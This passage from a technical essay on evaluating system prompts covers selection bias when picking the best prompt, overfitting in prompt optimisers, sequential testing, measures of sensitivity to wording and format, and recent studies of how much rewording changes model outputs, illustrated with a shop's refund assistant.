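Ten runs of each case would cut the bias for 20 versions to about 1.4 points. But real prompts differ in which cases they handle well, so a version can win because the test set happens to contain more of the cases it handles well. If the versions are equally good on average and D is 0.02 between any two of them, the bias is 4.9 points with one run and 2.4 points with ten. Rerunning the winner on the same cases removes only the bias from random variation between runs, while testing it on new cases also removes the bias from which cases were chosen.

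Choosing the prompt with the highest score is still sensible, but the author should not trust the score itself. If the true averages of the 20 prompts had a standard deviation of 2 points, the winner would score about 5.9 points above the mean, but its true average would be only about 2.4 points above it.

The bias can also make a search seem to have missed a better prompt. In *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026), the best prompt in an optimiser's archive looked 2.1 points more accurate on the test data than the prompt the optimiser returned. When the researchers picked the best prompt on half of the test data and compared it with the returned prompt on the other half, the advantage disappeared (−0.1 points).

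### Automatic optimisers and an afternoon of edits

Prompt optimisers make this selection many times. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026), small Qwen models rewrote their own instructions for tasks such as sorting questions by type. In each round the model wrote four new versions, and the program kept the best one if it beat the current instruction on a fixed set of cases. The final version scored 13 to 20 points higher on the selection cases than on 600 other cases when the selection set had 16 cases, and 1 to 5 points higher when it had 256.

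The inflation can hide a complete lack of progress. When Hu and Tang started a newer model from an instruction that already worked well, the first four searches with 16 cases showed average gains of 12.5 and 14.1 points on two tasks, but the real changes were −2.2 and 0.0. With GEPA, a widely used optimiser that revises prompts based on their failures, 16 validation cases showed an improvement of 18.8 points on a set of banking questions, but the real improvement was 1.2.

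Using more cases to select a prompt reliably made the reported scores more accurate, but it didn't always produce better prompts. GEPA's real gains were about the same with 16 cases as with 256, because testing each version on fewer cases let it try ten times as many versions. For MIPROv2, an optimiser that chooses from a fixed list of instructions, more cases raised the real gain on one task from 5.8 to 11.4 points. A small set can therefore be adequate for searching, provided that the author measures the result on other cases.

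Requiring statistical significance before accepting each edit also works poorly. In Hu and Tang's experiments on sorting questions, this rule rejected many real improvements, so the final prompts scored 7 to 12 points lower than those found by keeping whichever version scored higher. They suggest scoring the first and final versions on 64 cases not used in the search. This removed the average bias, though individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

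Some optimised prompts are worse than the ones they replace. In *MAGE* (2026), GEPA used 30 training examples to produce prompts that scored 34.0%, compared with 62.4% for the original. According to *TextReg*, one warning sign is a prompt that keeps getting longer as it collects narrow instructions for particular examples. But overfitting isn't always severe. Across 17 edited prompts in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, the average gain was 7.9 points on the cases used for selection and 5.2 on unseen ones. *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction* (2026) refined its prompts on 150 clinical notes and found almost the same agreement between prompts on 150 held-back notes.

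*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) stresses that the bias comes from choosing and measuring on the same data, so it affects people as well as optimisers. A prompt writer who tries 20 edits and keeps each one that beats the best score so far ends up with the highest of 21 scores. If none of the edits had any effect, that score will still be almost 5 points too high. People rarely count the versions they discarded, so it is worth keeping a list.

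### Stopping a test early

An author may want to end a test early, for example if the new prompt wins the first 12 changed cases in a row. But checking for significance repeatedly, and stopping as soon as the p-value falls below 5%, produces too many false alarms. If two prompts are equally good, a test with five equally spaced checks will wrongly show a difference about 14% of the time, and one with ten checks about 19%.

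*PACE* (2026) uses a test whose result can be checked after every case. It works like a series of bets on the new prompt, starting with a stake of 1. Each case that only the new prompt passes multiplies the stake by 1.5, and each case that only the old prompt passes halves it. Cases where both pass or both fail leave it unchanged. *PACE* accepts the new prompt if the stake reaches 20, which takes eight wins without a loss, or ten wins and one loss. If the prompts are equally good, the average stake stays at 1, so the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20.

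The cases must come in random order, since a series of easy returns at the start would be a poor guide to the rest. The guarantee also covers only one decision about one new prompt. Hu and Tang note that it no longer holds if the prompt's author first picks the best of several versions on the same cases, or reuses those cases to test successive edits.

The author can stop a test after a serious failure without doing such a calculation. For example, if the new prompt produces a reply telling a customer to keep using a heater that gave them a shock, the author can fix the prompt right away.

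## Methods for measuring sensitivity to wording and format

The comparisons in the last section treated each prompt as one fixed text, so they can't show whether a prompt did better because its rule was better or because its wording happened to work well, however many cases the test contains. To find out, the tester needs several versions of the prompt that mean the same thing. Testers usually write these variants, check that they keep the meaning, run each of them on the same cases and summarise how the results differ.

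### Rewording the prompt or the customer's message

Rewording the developer's prompt shows how much the results depend on its wording, which matters when the developer compares prompts or plans to edit one. But the shop will deploy only one wording, so an average over ten wordings doesn't measure the pass rate its customers will experience.

Rewording the customer's message tests whether two people with the same problem get the same treatment. Customers will use all of these wordings, so the prompt's pass rate after deployment depends partly on its average pass rate across realistic ones.

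Researchers often use "the prompt" to mean either the template around a question or the request itself, so it helps to check which one a study changed before applying its results to a system prompt. *ProSA* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) varied both. For tests with a known right answer, it put the same questions into 12 different templates. For open-ended requests, it used two models to rewrite the requests themselves.

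### Checking that the meaning stays the same

A model can write variants of a prompt in seconds, but some will be wrong. Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, generated about 5,000 paraphrases of task instructions and checked them by hand. They accepted 90% for one group of tasks and 84% for another. Leaving the rejected ones in barely changed their rankings of models, so they suggest that hand-checking may be unnecessary.

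That advice doesn't suit a developer with ten variants. At those rates, the chance that at least one is wrong is between 65% and 82%, and one bad variant can account for the whole gap between the best and worst scores. If the prompts are short, the developer can read all ten in a few minutes.

Changing "within 30 days of delivery" to "within a month of delivery" in the refund prompt can change the right answer on day 31, even though the phrases look equivalent. Software that scores the similarity of two texts would probably miss the difference. In *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, Alkaeed (2026) used such software to replace medical terms in exam questions with synonyms. One listed swap replaces "auscultation" (listening to the body) with "stethoscope", the instrument used to do it.

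A variant can also leave out information the model needs. In the master's thesis *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) removed a template that asked "What is this question asking for? Where is the Eiffel Tower?" and expected the answer "other location". The template didn't list the possible labels, so no model could guess the expected one. Keeping it would have made every model look sensitive to wording.

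A variant that adds information changes more than the prompt's wording. Some of the templates in *ProSA* gave the model a role, encouragement or extra requirements for the output. If a variant with an extra requirement scores higher, the reason may be that the original prompt omitted something the model needed, rather than how it was worded.

### Summarising the results

Let y(i, x) be the share of acceptable runs when wording i handles case x, and let m_i be the average of these shares over all cases, which is the wording's pass rate. With V wordings, the common summaries are:

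| Summary | Definition |
|---|---|
| Spread | largest m_i − smallest m_i |
| Standard deviation | √( sum over wordings of (m_i − average m)² / (V − 1) ) |
| Quantile | the 5% quantile is the pass rate that only 5% of wordings fall below |
| Worst wording per case | average over cases of the smallest y(i, x) |
| Same verdict | share of cases whose verdict is the same under every wording |

The spread between the best and worst wordings is easy to understand, but it grows with the number of wordings tested. If pass rates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 points, the expected spread is about 6 points with four wordings, 9 with ten and 15 with a hundred. Spreads from studies with different numbers of wordings are therefore not comparable. The standard deviation doesn't have this problem.

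The spread, standard deviation and quantiles also use only the total for each wording, which can hide a lot. Suppose the author tries four wordings on four messages from customers who are all due a refund:

| Case | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jumper, day 10 | fail | pass | pass | pass |
| Coat, day 30 | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Faulty kettle, day 90 | pass | pass | fail | pass |
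| Faulty lamp, day 200 | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| Pass rate | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

The prompt is sensitive to wording. No case passes under all four wordings, so the average for the worst wording per case is 0%. The share of cases with the same verdict under all four is also 0%. The summary statistics don't show this sensitivity because the pass rate is 75% under every wording, which makes the spread and standard deviation zero and every quantile 75%. If a colleague replaces wording 1 with wording 2, the pass rate won't change, but customers like the one with the coat will start getting refusals.

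Sadrieh measured how common this pattern is. The thesis takes the gap between the best and worst wording on each case and averages these gaps to get a local span. The gap between the best and worst totals is the global span. The share of the local span that comes from the interaction between wording and case is then

interaction = 1 − global span / local span

The share is 0 if one wording is best and another is worst on every case, and 1 in the example above. Across 11 datasets and four models, it averaged 54%, so comparing the best and worst totals missed more than half of the variation seen in individual cases. The share exceeded 70% on some datasets but was 15% on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test on which a few templates did badly on almost every case. Sadrieh had fine-tuned these models, which had at most 8 billion parameters, so the exact figure may not apply to a commercial model.

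A prompt that fails a case under every wording shows no sensitivity to wording on that case, so Sadrieh also reports the variance for only the cases that the model solves under at least one wording. A simpler option for a developer is to report both the share of cases that get the same verdict under every wording and the share that pass under every wording.

### Repeating the original wording

An assistant that samples its replies would give different results even if all the wordings were identical. Many studies nevertheless run each wording once and treat all the differences in results as effects of wording.

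For the 100 cases in the last section, the variance between runs of the same case, W, averaged 0.06. Random variation alone therefore gives the pass rate of one round a standard deviation of 2.45 percentage points. If ten wordings work equally well and the author runs one round with each, the expected gap between the best and worst pass rates is 7.5 points.

Summaries for individual cases are even more vulnerable to random variation. If a case passes 90% of the time under every wording, testing it once with each of twelve wordings will produce both passes and failures 72% of the time. With 100 such cases, Sadrieh's interaction share would be about 86%, even though wording had no effect.

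The remedy is a control. An author who runs ten rewordings once each should also run the original wording ten times on the same cases. It is best to mix the two kinds of run together, because the provider may change something between Monday and Tuesday. The variation among the repeats shows what chance alone produces. Suppose the standard deviation of the pass rate is 4.0 points across the rewordings and 2.4 points across the repeats. Variances add, so the part due to wording is

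√(4.0² − 2.4²) = 3.2 points

A standard deviation calculated from only ten totals is uncertain by about a quarter of its value. The author can estimate the chance part better by calculating W from the repeated runs of each case and dividing it by the number of cases.

Bellibatlu and colleagues controlled for randomness in judge models by subtracting each judge's disagreement with itself on identical instructions. More often, researchers try to remove the randomness. Zhuo and colleagues and Sadrieh used greedy decoding. Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024), in *What Did I Do Wrong?*, set the temperature to zero and fixed the seed, which they describe as "quasi-deterministic". This approach works reasonably well for small models on the researchers' own hardware, but it doesn't help a developer whose model doesn't accept a temperature setting.

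### From one format to hundreds

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) studies changes that seem unimportant, such as changes to colons, spaces and capital letters. Its tool, FormatSpread, builds prompt formats from a small grammar. Each field has a label such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a slot for the text. The grammar varies the separators, capitalization, spacing between fields and list numbering, but never the words, so the variants don't need to be checked for changes in meaning.

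Running hundreds of formats on every case would be expensive, so FormatSpread uses Thompson sampling to search for the best and worst formats. It keeps a probability distribution for the accuracy of each format, based on the results so far. In each round, it draws one random value from every distribution, runs the format with the highest value on a small batch of new cases, and updates that format's distribution. Formats that look accurate therefore get most of the runs. After half the runs, the tool searches for the worst format in the same way. With 320 formats and 51,200 runs, its estimate was within 1 point of the true spread, compared with 4 points when every format got an equal number of runs.

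On some tasks the spread reached 76 points with LLaMA-2-13B and 88 points with the larger LLaMA-2-70B. GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points over 53 tasks. These models are long out of date, but another finding bears on how to search for a good format. When Sclar and colleagues made two small changes to a format in succession, accuracy rose both times or fell both times in about a third of the trials, which is what chance would produce. Adjusting a format one punctuation mark at a time may therefore work no better than picking formats at random.

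Mizrahi and colleagues did the same kind of study with paraphrases. Changing "excludes" to "lacks" in an instruction cost one model 28 points on average and gained a larger model from the same family 46. They argue that the right summary depends on who needs it. A company that publishes a model should report its average over many wordings, since its customers will all write their own. A developer with one fixed prompt should look at the maximum, because only the best wording will go into use. For a product that needs both, they combine the two:

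saturation = 1 − (maximum − average)

combined score = saturation × maximum

On a rhyming task, the model Falcon scored 0.74 with the best wording but averaged only 0.17 across wordings. Its saturation was 0.43 and its combined score was 0.32.

The score of the best of 200 wordings is biased upward, just like the score of the best of many prompts, so Mizrahi and colleagues advise checking the chosen wording on new cases. To estimate the average score across wordings for OpenAI's models, they picked one paraphrase at random for each case. One pass through the cases therefore sampled many wordings but took no more model calls than testing one. They repeated this 20 times.

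### Estimating the results of many wordings from few runs

Testing 100 wordings of the refund prompt on 140 cases makes a grid of 14,000 cells. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes PromptEval, a method that fills in most of such a grid by calculation.

The tester first picks a small number of cells so that every wording and every case appears about equally often, then runs only those. The method fits a model from educational testing to the results. In its simplest form, each wording i has a quality θ_i, each case j has a difficulty β_j, and the chance of a pass is

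P(pass) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ_i − β_j)))

A wording with a quality of 1.5 would pass an easy case (difficulty −1) 92% of the time and a hard one (difficulty 1) 62% of the time. PromptEval estimates each wording's pass rate by combining its observed results with predictions like these for the missing cells. Sorting the estimated pass rates gives their distribution across wordings, including quantiles.

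Maia Polo and colleagues accurately estimated the quantiles of performance across 100 templates on the knowledge test MMLU, using only as many runs as it would take to test two to four templates in full. Estimating the median took the fewest runs, and estimating the extremes took more. They interpret the 95% quantile as what an expert prompt writer could achieve and the 5% quantile as what an unskilled user might get. For a system prompt, the 5% quantile shows how badly the prompt could perform if its author were unlucky in choosing the wording.

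The formula assumes that a better wording is better on every case, so it leaves out the large interaction between wording and case that Sadrieh found. If we fitted it to the four-by-four example, all wordings would have the same quality and all cases the same difficulty, and every cell would get a predicted pass rate of 75%. The totals would be right, but the fit would not show that each wording fails a different customer. PromptEval is therefore useful for estimating how lucky a wording was overall, but poor at finding the cases that depend on the wording.

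### How many wordings to try

*ReliableEval* (Lior, Habba and colleagues, 2025) gives a rule for choosing the number of prompt variants. The tester first decides how far the average score over a sample of wordings may be from the average over all wordings, and how often it may be further off, for example more than 1 point off at most 5% of the time. The tester then writes about 100 variants, runs a cheap reference model on all of them, and draws many random subsets of each size. The number of variants needed is the smallest subset size at which 95% of the subsets have an average within 1 point of the average for all 100. Finally, the tester runs the models of interest on that many variants.

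In the tests, the required number differed between models and between benchmarks. The number for a small Llama model was a safe upper limit for a much larger one, so the reference runs can use little compute.

When the standard deviation between wordings is roughly known, a formula gives nearly the same answer without the reference runs:

number of wordings ≈ (1.96 × standard deviation / tolerance)²

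With a standard deviation of 3 points, a tolerance of 1 point requires 35 wordings and a tolerance of 3 points requires 4. For the 1-point tolerance, the subset method would give about 26, because it compares each subset with the 100 wordings it came from, and a large subset can't differ much from those.

Lior and colleagues apply the same tolerance to the variance across wordings, but it is very loose for a variance. On a scale from 0 to 1, a standard deviation of 3 points is a variance of 0.0009, far below a tolerance of 0.01. The rule therefore limits the error in the average but barely limits the error in the measured sensitivity. They also leave open how random sampling of the outputs affects the number.

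### Changing several features together

Layout, order and phrasing may affect each other, so testing them one at a time from a single starting point can mislead. In *DOVE*, Habba, Arviv and colleagues jointly varied five features of multiple-choice questions: the phrasing of the instruction (13 versions), the options' labels (6), separators (7) and order (6), and whether the prompt contained worked examples (2). This gives 6,552 versions of each question. The data set contains 250 million outputs and would have cost over $25,000 to produce on a commercial cloud service.

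To isolate the effect of one feature, they averaged the accuracy for each of its values over all combinations of the other features. For the model Mistral, the best and worst phrasings still differed by 8 points after averaging. They also tried several ways to pick a good prompt from a limited number of runs. Choosing the best value of each feature separately worked better than choosing the best complete prompt until the number of runs reached tens of millions, probably because each feature's average uses many runs, while each complete prompt has only a few.

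A developer can copy this on a small scale. Three layouts, three orders of the rules and four phrasings of the refund prompt make 36 combinations. The developer could test twelve of them, chosen so that each layout and each order appears four times and each phrasing three times.

*DOVE* also records the share of versions under which a model answers each question correctly. For some questions, that share was zero. If a test case for the refund prompt fails under every version, the cause is probably a missing rule or a wrong expected answer, which rewording won't fix.

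### Three ways to put a number on sensitivity

Zhuo and colleagues define the PromptSensiScore, which compares the results for one case under every pair of wordings and averages the differences:

S = sum over pairs of |Y(i) − Y(j)| / number of pairs

Y is 1 for a correct output and 0 for an incorrect one, or a quality score between 0 and 1. The final score is the average of S over all cases. In the four-by-four example, three of the six pairs disagree on each case, so the score is 0.5. Zhuo and colleagues generally regard a score below 0.1 as highly robust, but that threshold assumes deterministic outputs. With W = 0.06, about 12% of verdicts change between two runs of an identical prompt, so the refund prompt would score about 0.12 even if wording had no effect. A developer should compute the same score for repeats of the original wording and subtract it from the score across wordings.

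Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, object that measures based on correctness treat all wrong answers alike. A model that always makes the same mistake and a model that makes a new one for each wording can get the same score. Their index uses probabilities instead. For every pair of wordings x_i and x_j, it takes the reply y_j that the model wrote under x_j and asks how much less or more likely that reply is under x_i:

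index = sum over i and j of |ln( P(y_j given x_i) / P(y_j given x_j) )| / L_j, divided by N(N − 1)

Here L_j is the length of the reply in tokens and N is the number of wordings. If the log-probability of a 40-token reply falls from −20 to −28 under another wording, that pair contributes 8/40 = 0.2. The index can be computed without reference answers and works for free text. In tests of eight small models, changing the template had the largest effect on multiple-choice questions, and paraphrasing usually had the largest effect on open-ended requests. This is a reason to test more variants of phrasing than of punctuation when an assistant writes free text.

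Errica and colleagues wrote their measures for developers who use a model to sort texts into classes. Suppose the assistant's verdict can be "refund", "refuse" or "ask for details". They collect the verdicts on one message under 30 rephrasings and compute

sensitivity = −(sum over verdicts of q · ln q) / ln C

where q is the share of rephrasings that lead to a verdict and C is the number of possible verdicts. If 27 rephrasings lead to a refund and three to a refusal, the sensitivity is 0.30. It is 0 if all 30 agree, even if they are all wrong.

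Their second measure, consistency, compares two messages that should get the same verdict. It equals 1 minus half the sum of the absolute differences between their shares of each verdict. If a second message gets 15 refunds and 15 refusals, the consistency of the pair is 1 − (0.4 + 0.4)/2 = 0.6. Errica and colleagues say high consistency suggests that rephrasings cause similar mistakes across a class, so the prompt needs work. But the shares don't record which rephrasing caused which mistake. All four customers in the earlier example have 75% refunds and 25% refusals, which gives a consistency of 1, although each wording fails a different customer.

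| Measure | What it compares | Needs graded outputs | Needs token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptSensiScore | Results for one case under two wordings | yes | no |
| POSIX | Probability of one reply under two wordings | no | yes |
| Sensitivity (Errica and colleagues) | Verdicts on one case across all wordings | no | no |
| Consistency (Errica and colleagues) | Verdicts on two cases with the same right answer | yes | no |

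### One prompt and a small budget

For the refund prompt, I would leave out POSIX first. It requires the probability of a given reply under a different prompt, which commercial services don't usually provide. It can also penalise harmless changes in how the assistant phrases a correct answer. FormatSpread and PromptEval are worthwhile for people with hundreds of variants, but most developers have fewer. Sclar and colleagues themselves say that people building systems can reasonably choose one format that works well enough.

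The PromptSensiScore with a same-wording control suits the shop better because it reuses the test cases and the grader. The author could write five rewordings, check them against the list of requirements, run each once on the 140 cases, and run the original five times on the same cases. That makes 1,400 runs, or £14 at the earlier price of 1p each. If the score is 0.15 across the rewordings and 0.12 across the repeats, rewording adds little to the variation that already occurs by chance.

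The results for each case are more useful than the score. Suppose the message about the faulty lamp passes all five runs of the original wording but only two of the five rewordings. If wording made no difference, three failures in ten runs would all fall among the rewordings 8% of the time, and with 140 cases this may well happen in at least one of them. So the author should run the lamp message another ten or twenty times under each suspicious wording before drawing a conclusion.

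*ProSA* found that models were most sensitive to wording when they were least confident of the right answer. If the difference is real, it therefore suggests that the prompt leaves the model nearly undecided about the lamp case. Stating the rule for faulty items more plainly, rather than just keeping the lucky wording, may produce the right answer under every wording. *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction* (2026) criticizes researchers in this field for measuring sensitivity without using it to decide where a prompt needs work.

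Errica and colleagues' sensitivity measure is useful when nobody has written down the right answers. The shop could run 300 real messages under the same five rewordings and list those whose verdict changes more across rewordings than across repeated runs of the same wording. Staff who know the policy could then grade the messages on that list. The list will miss messages that get the wrong verdict under every wording, so staff would need to grade a separate sample to find those.

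The author may also want to know whether a new idea is better than an old one, for example whether asking about faults first works better than listing the exceptions first. If scores for different wordings of the same idea have a standard deviation of 3 points, the difference between one wording of each idea has a standard deviation of 4.2 points from wording alone, however many cases the test contains. Averaging over five wordings of each idea reduces this to 1.9 points.

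## How much wording matters with current models

In the last example, we assumed that rewording a prompt shifts its pass rate by a standard deviation of 3 points. Researchers disagree about whether current models are that sensitive. Some think much of the sensitivity in older studies came from bad grading, while others still measure large effects in models released in 2026. The answer depends on the task and on whether we look at total scores or individual answers.

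### Sensitivity that came from the grader

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that prompt sensitivity is largely an artefact of rigid answer matching. They tested GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and four openly available models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates for each benchmark. For the multiple-choice tests, the templates differed in their instructions, answer-option labels and requested answer format. For example, one asked for "Your choice: [option]" and another ended with "I select:".

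The researchers graded the results with both conventional methods and a judge model. For multiple-choice questions, the conventional method takes the option with the highest probability as the model's answer. For free text, it applies fixed matching rules. The judge model received the question, the correct answer and the tested model's reply, and decided whether the reply matched the correct answer.

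Under the conventional method, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, its average accuracy was 90% and the standard deviation was 0.5 points. Guessing among four options would give about 25%, so the conventional method probably failed to pick up the model's answers with the worst template. The ranking of the four open models also varied less between templates with the judge. The average rank correlation between two templates, which is 1 when the order is identical, rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

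Rigid scoring rules cause similar problems with free-text answers. On NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, the conventional score counts shared words, so "Fifty years" gets half credit when the reference answer is "50 years". A template that leads a model to spell out numbers would therefore look worse than it is.

On mathematics problems, software that recognises equivalent expressions gave scores about as stable as the judge model's. Using the judge also cut the standard deviation of the older Llama-2-7B-Chat's scores from 14.1 points to 1.8, so newer models don't explain the stability. A developer whose pass rate drops sharply after a small rewording should therefore read some of the failed outputs before blaming the prompt.

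### Stable totals, changing answers

Hua and colleagues also had three students grade answers to 50 questions from each benchmark, using one model per benchmark and all 12 templates. The table shows how often a question got the same verdict, right or wrong, under every template:

| Benchmark | Model | Same verdict under all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | GPT-4.1-mini | 88% |
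| ARC-Challenge (school science) | Gemma-2 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | Gemma-2 | 80% |
| MATH (competition problems) | GPT-4.1-mini | 68% |
| NarrativeQA (stories) | GPT-4.1-mini | 66% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | Gemma-2 | 52% |

Hua and colleagues conclude that templates have minimal impact on whether an answer is correct. That is hard to accept for GPQA, where nearly half of the questions were answered correctly under some templates and incorrectly under others. Agreement across 12 templates is a strict standard, but we can also use the students' grades to estimate how often just two templates disagree. Based on the agreement statistic that the researchers report, two templates disagree on about 4% of the ARC-Challenge questions and, if Gemma-2's accuracy on GPQA was between 30% and 70%, roughly 15% of the GPQA questions.

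These changes are compatible with the small standard deviation of the total. ARC-Challenge has about 1,200 test questions. If the results from two templates differ at random on 4% of them, the standard deviation of the total should be √(0.04 / 2 / 1,200), or about 0.4 points, close to the 0.5 that Hua and colleagues measured. The wording changed some individual answers, but the gains and losses largely cancelled out.

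Not all of the changed verdicts are due to wording. For MATH, the researchers also changed the worked examples in each template. Although they used greedy decoding throughout, rounding errors may have changed some answers, especially for a model that runs on a company's servers. They report no repeated runs of a single template, which would have helped measure this effect.

Their evidence is therefore strong against the idea that wording causes huge swings in total scores, but much weaker against the idea that two people who phrase the same hard question differently may get different answers.

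### Short factual answers

In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) reworded the questions themselves, which is like varying the customer's message. They had Llama 3.3 70B replace words with synonyms or change the sentence structure, for example from active to passive. They tested 23 models on the original and altered versions of three benchmarks. On MMLU, which has nearly 16,000 multiple-choice questions, average accuracy fell by 7.7 points with synonyms and 1.6 points with new sentence structures.

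The researchers set the temperature to zero and don't report repeated runs, but random variation between runs can't explain the average drop in accuracy from synonyms. With so many questions, that variation would give one model's accuracy a standard deviation of at most 0.4 points.

More seriously, some synonyms changed the question. In one of the researchers' examples, about the psychologist Abraham Maslow, the correct option "Hierarchy of needs" became "Ladder of necessities", and the wrong option "Expectancy-value" became "Anticipation-benefit". The original options are names of theories, so the new version also tests whether the model can recognise them from paraphrased names. Larger models lost more accuracy on MMLU than smaller ones, which makes sense if the synonyms replaced terms that only the larger models knew.

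Kostić and colleagues conclude that models depend more on surface word patterns than on grammar. Another possible explanation is that the models saw the original questions during training. Either way, a developer who rewords a prompt should keep technical terms and product names unchanged.

The effects were smaller on the other two tests. On SQuAD, where the model finds an answer in a passage, the average word-overlap score fell by 3.4 points with synonyms and 2.7 with new sentence structures. On AMEGA, a test of free-text clinical answers marked out of 50, scores fell by 1.25 marks with synonyms and 0.54 with new sentence structures. The latter change was statistically significant for only five of the 23 models.

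In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for rewordings that cause wrong answers, rather than typical ones. They trained a small model to rewrite factual questions and rewarded it for rewrites that kept the meaning, differed from one another and made another model answer wrongly. They then gave GPT-5 five rewrites of each question it had already answered correctly. GPT-5 got at least one rewrite wrong for 12% to 26% of the questions, depending on the dataset and the size of the rewriting model. With one rewrite per question, it got 4.5% to 10% wrong.

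These figures probably overstate the effect of ordinary rewording. The rewriting model's instructions suggested double negatives and archaic language, which few customers use. On one of the three datasets, PopQA, the researchers graded by exact match, the kind of rule Hua and colleagues criticise. Some rewrites may also have changed the meaning. On TruthfulQA, the judge model accepted 87% of the first rewrites as equivalent, while people checking a sample of 100 questions accepted 83%. That 4-point gap isn't much smaller than GPT-5's 6% error rate on single rewrites from the same rewriting model.

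Yu and colleagues turned off sampling for the models that answered, but they report no control in which a model answers the original question five more times. That control matters because they selected questions that GPT-5 had answered correctly once and then gave it five chances to fail. If GPT-5 had a 94% chance of answering each question correctly, whatever the wording, it would fail at least once in five tries on about 27% of them.

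Few of a strong model's short factual answers will probably change when a prompt is reworded in an ordinary way that keeps the technical terms. A deliberate search can still find rewordings that cause errors.

### Open-ended writing

The clearest evidence of sensitivity in the newest models comes from creative writing. Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen (2026), in *AlienBench*, asked ten models to describe an alien creature. Three judge models then counted how many of ten features, such as body symmetry and way of moving, differed in kind from those of typical Earth animals. The researchers ran the original prompt 30 times and each of five rewordings ten times, all at a temperature of 1. The table gives the average scores out of ten for two models:

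| Start of the prompt | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| "Imagine a creature that lives on an alien planet" (original) | 4.26 | 3.07 |
| "Picture an organism that lives on a planet other than Earth" | 6.57 | 4.10 |
| "Describe, in detail, a creature that lives on another planet" | 3.80 | 2.53 |
| "Imagine a living being that evolved on a planet other than Earth" | 4.50 | 5.07 |
| "Think of a creature that comes from an alien planet" | 3.97 | 2.13 |
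| "Envision a creature found on an alien world" | 3.93 | 4.27 |

Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen acknowledge that sampling noise may contribute to such differences, and their repeated runs let us estimate how much. Individual replies to the original prompt had a standard deviation of 1.50 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 1.04 for GPT-6 Astra. If all five rewordings worked equally well, the highest and lowest averages of ten replies would typically differ by about 1.1 points for Claude and 0.8 for GPT-6 Astra, but the actual gaps were 2.8 and 2.9 points. After subtracting the variance due to chance, we estimate a standard deviation between wordings of about 1.1 points for Claude and 1.2 for GPT-6 Astra.

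Part of this effect comes from differences in meaning. All ten models scored higher with "organism" than with the original prompt, by an average of 2.4 points. "Organism" includes fungi and microbes, so it allows stranger answers than "creature" does. The version that begins "Describe, in detail" is much closer in meaning to the original, and neither of the two models' scores changed by more than chance could explain.

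But the rewording "Envision a creature found on an alien world" also means nearly the same as the original, and it raised GPT-6 Astra's score by 1.2 points, about three standard errors. Ten models and five rewordings give 50 such comparisons, so a single difference of this size is only mildly surprising.

The score measures how strange the creature is, not how good the description is, and longer descriptions tend to score higher because they mention more features. A developer of an app that writes stories or songs should therefore expect a reworded prompt to change the style or length of the output, even if every result stays acceptable. Whether the pass rate changes depends on what the test cases require. Rewording could easily make more outputs exceed a length limit, but it probably wouldn't make more of them fail a requirement to be in English.

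### Judgements

Deciding whether a worn jumper counts as faulty takes judgement, because there is no answer to look up. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied judgements of another kind with ProtectionBench, a set of 285 short scenes. In one scene, a healthy Labrador is standing in five centimetres of water when an e-book reader falls in, and the model must choose which to deal with first. Four human raters always chose the object, but the models often chose the person or animal, even though they were at little risk.

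To test the effect of wording, the researchers had Gemini 3.8 Flash rewrite every scene. Two other models checked the rewrites and rejected any that changed the meaning or the conditions, which left 262. Four models then answered each rewritten scene four times, and the researchers compared the results with four answers to the original:

| Model | Chose the person or animal, original wording | Reworded | 95% interval for the change, in points |
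|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.7% | 11.7% | −6.3 to +0.3 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 17.4% | 19.5% | −4.8 to +9.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 16.7% | 15.6% | −5.6 to +3.8 |
| Jev 1.13 | 78.6% | 73.0% | −22.3 to +9.8 |

Every interval includes zero, so Li and colleagues found no reliable shift. The intervals account for random variation between runs and for the overlap between scenes, many of which are variants of the same situation. But they are wide enough to allow changes of several points, and of more than 20 for Jev. Li and colleagues also tested only one rewrite per scene and reported only averages, so they could have missed changes in opposite directions that cancelled out.

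Repeated runs were essential here because DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi did not always make the same choice when the wording was identical. Over four runs per scene, each model made both choices on 35% to 38% of the full set of scenes.

Adding a new principle had a much larger effect than rewording the scene. In another experiment, Li and colleagues interrupted the reasoning of four openly available models and inserted a sentence. Inserting the principle that protecting people or animals takes priority over property made the models choose the person or animal 19 to 38 points more often than inserting a neutral sentence of the same length. A reminder that the object faced the greater damage shifted choices toward the object by at most about 5 points.

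A refund prompt probably works similarly. Adding "Always put the customer first" could change many borderline decisions, while rewording "Clearance items do not qualify for a refund" as "We cannot refund clearance items" would probably matter less on average.

### Agents

A prompt's wording can change how much work an agent does with little effect on its success rate. In *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents*, Weinberger and Hozez (2026) gave 24 small programming tasks to six large open models and Claude Sonnet 5, with up to 18 versions of the instructions. One version added a sentence telling the agent to develop several distinct approaches, compare their trade-offs and implement the best. This multiplied reasoning tokens by 2.4 to 7.4, depending on the model. The success rate was 95.2% with the added sentence and 96.5% without it.

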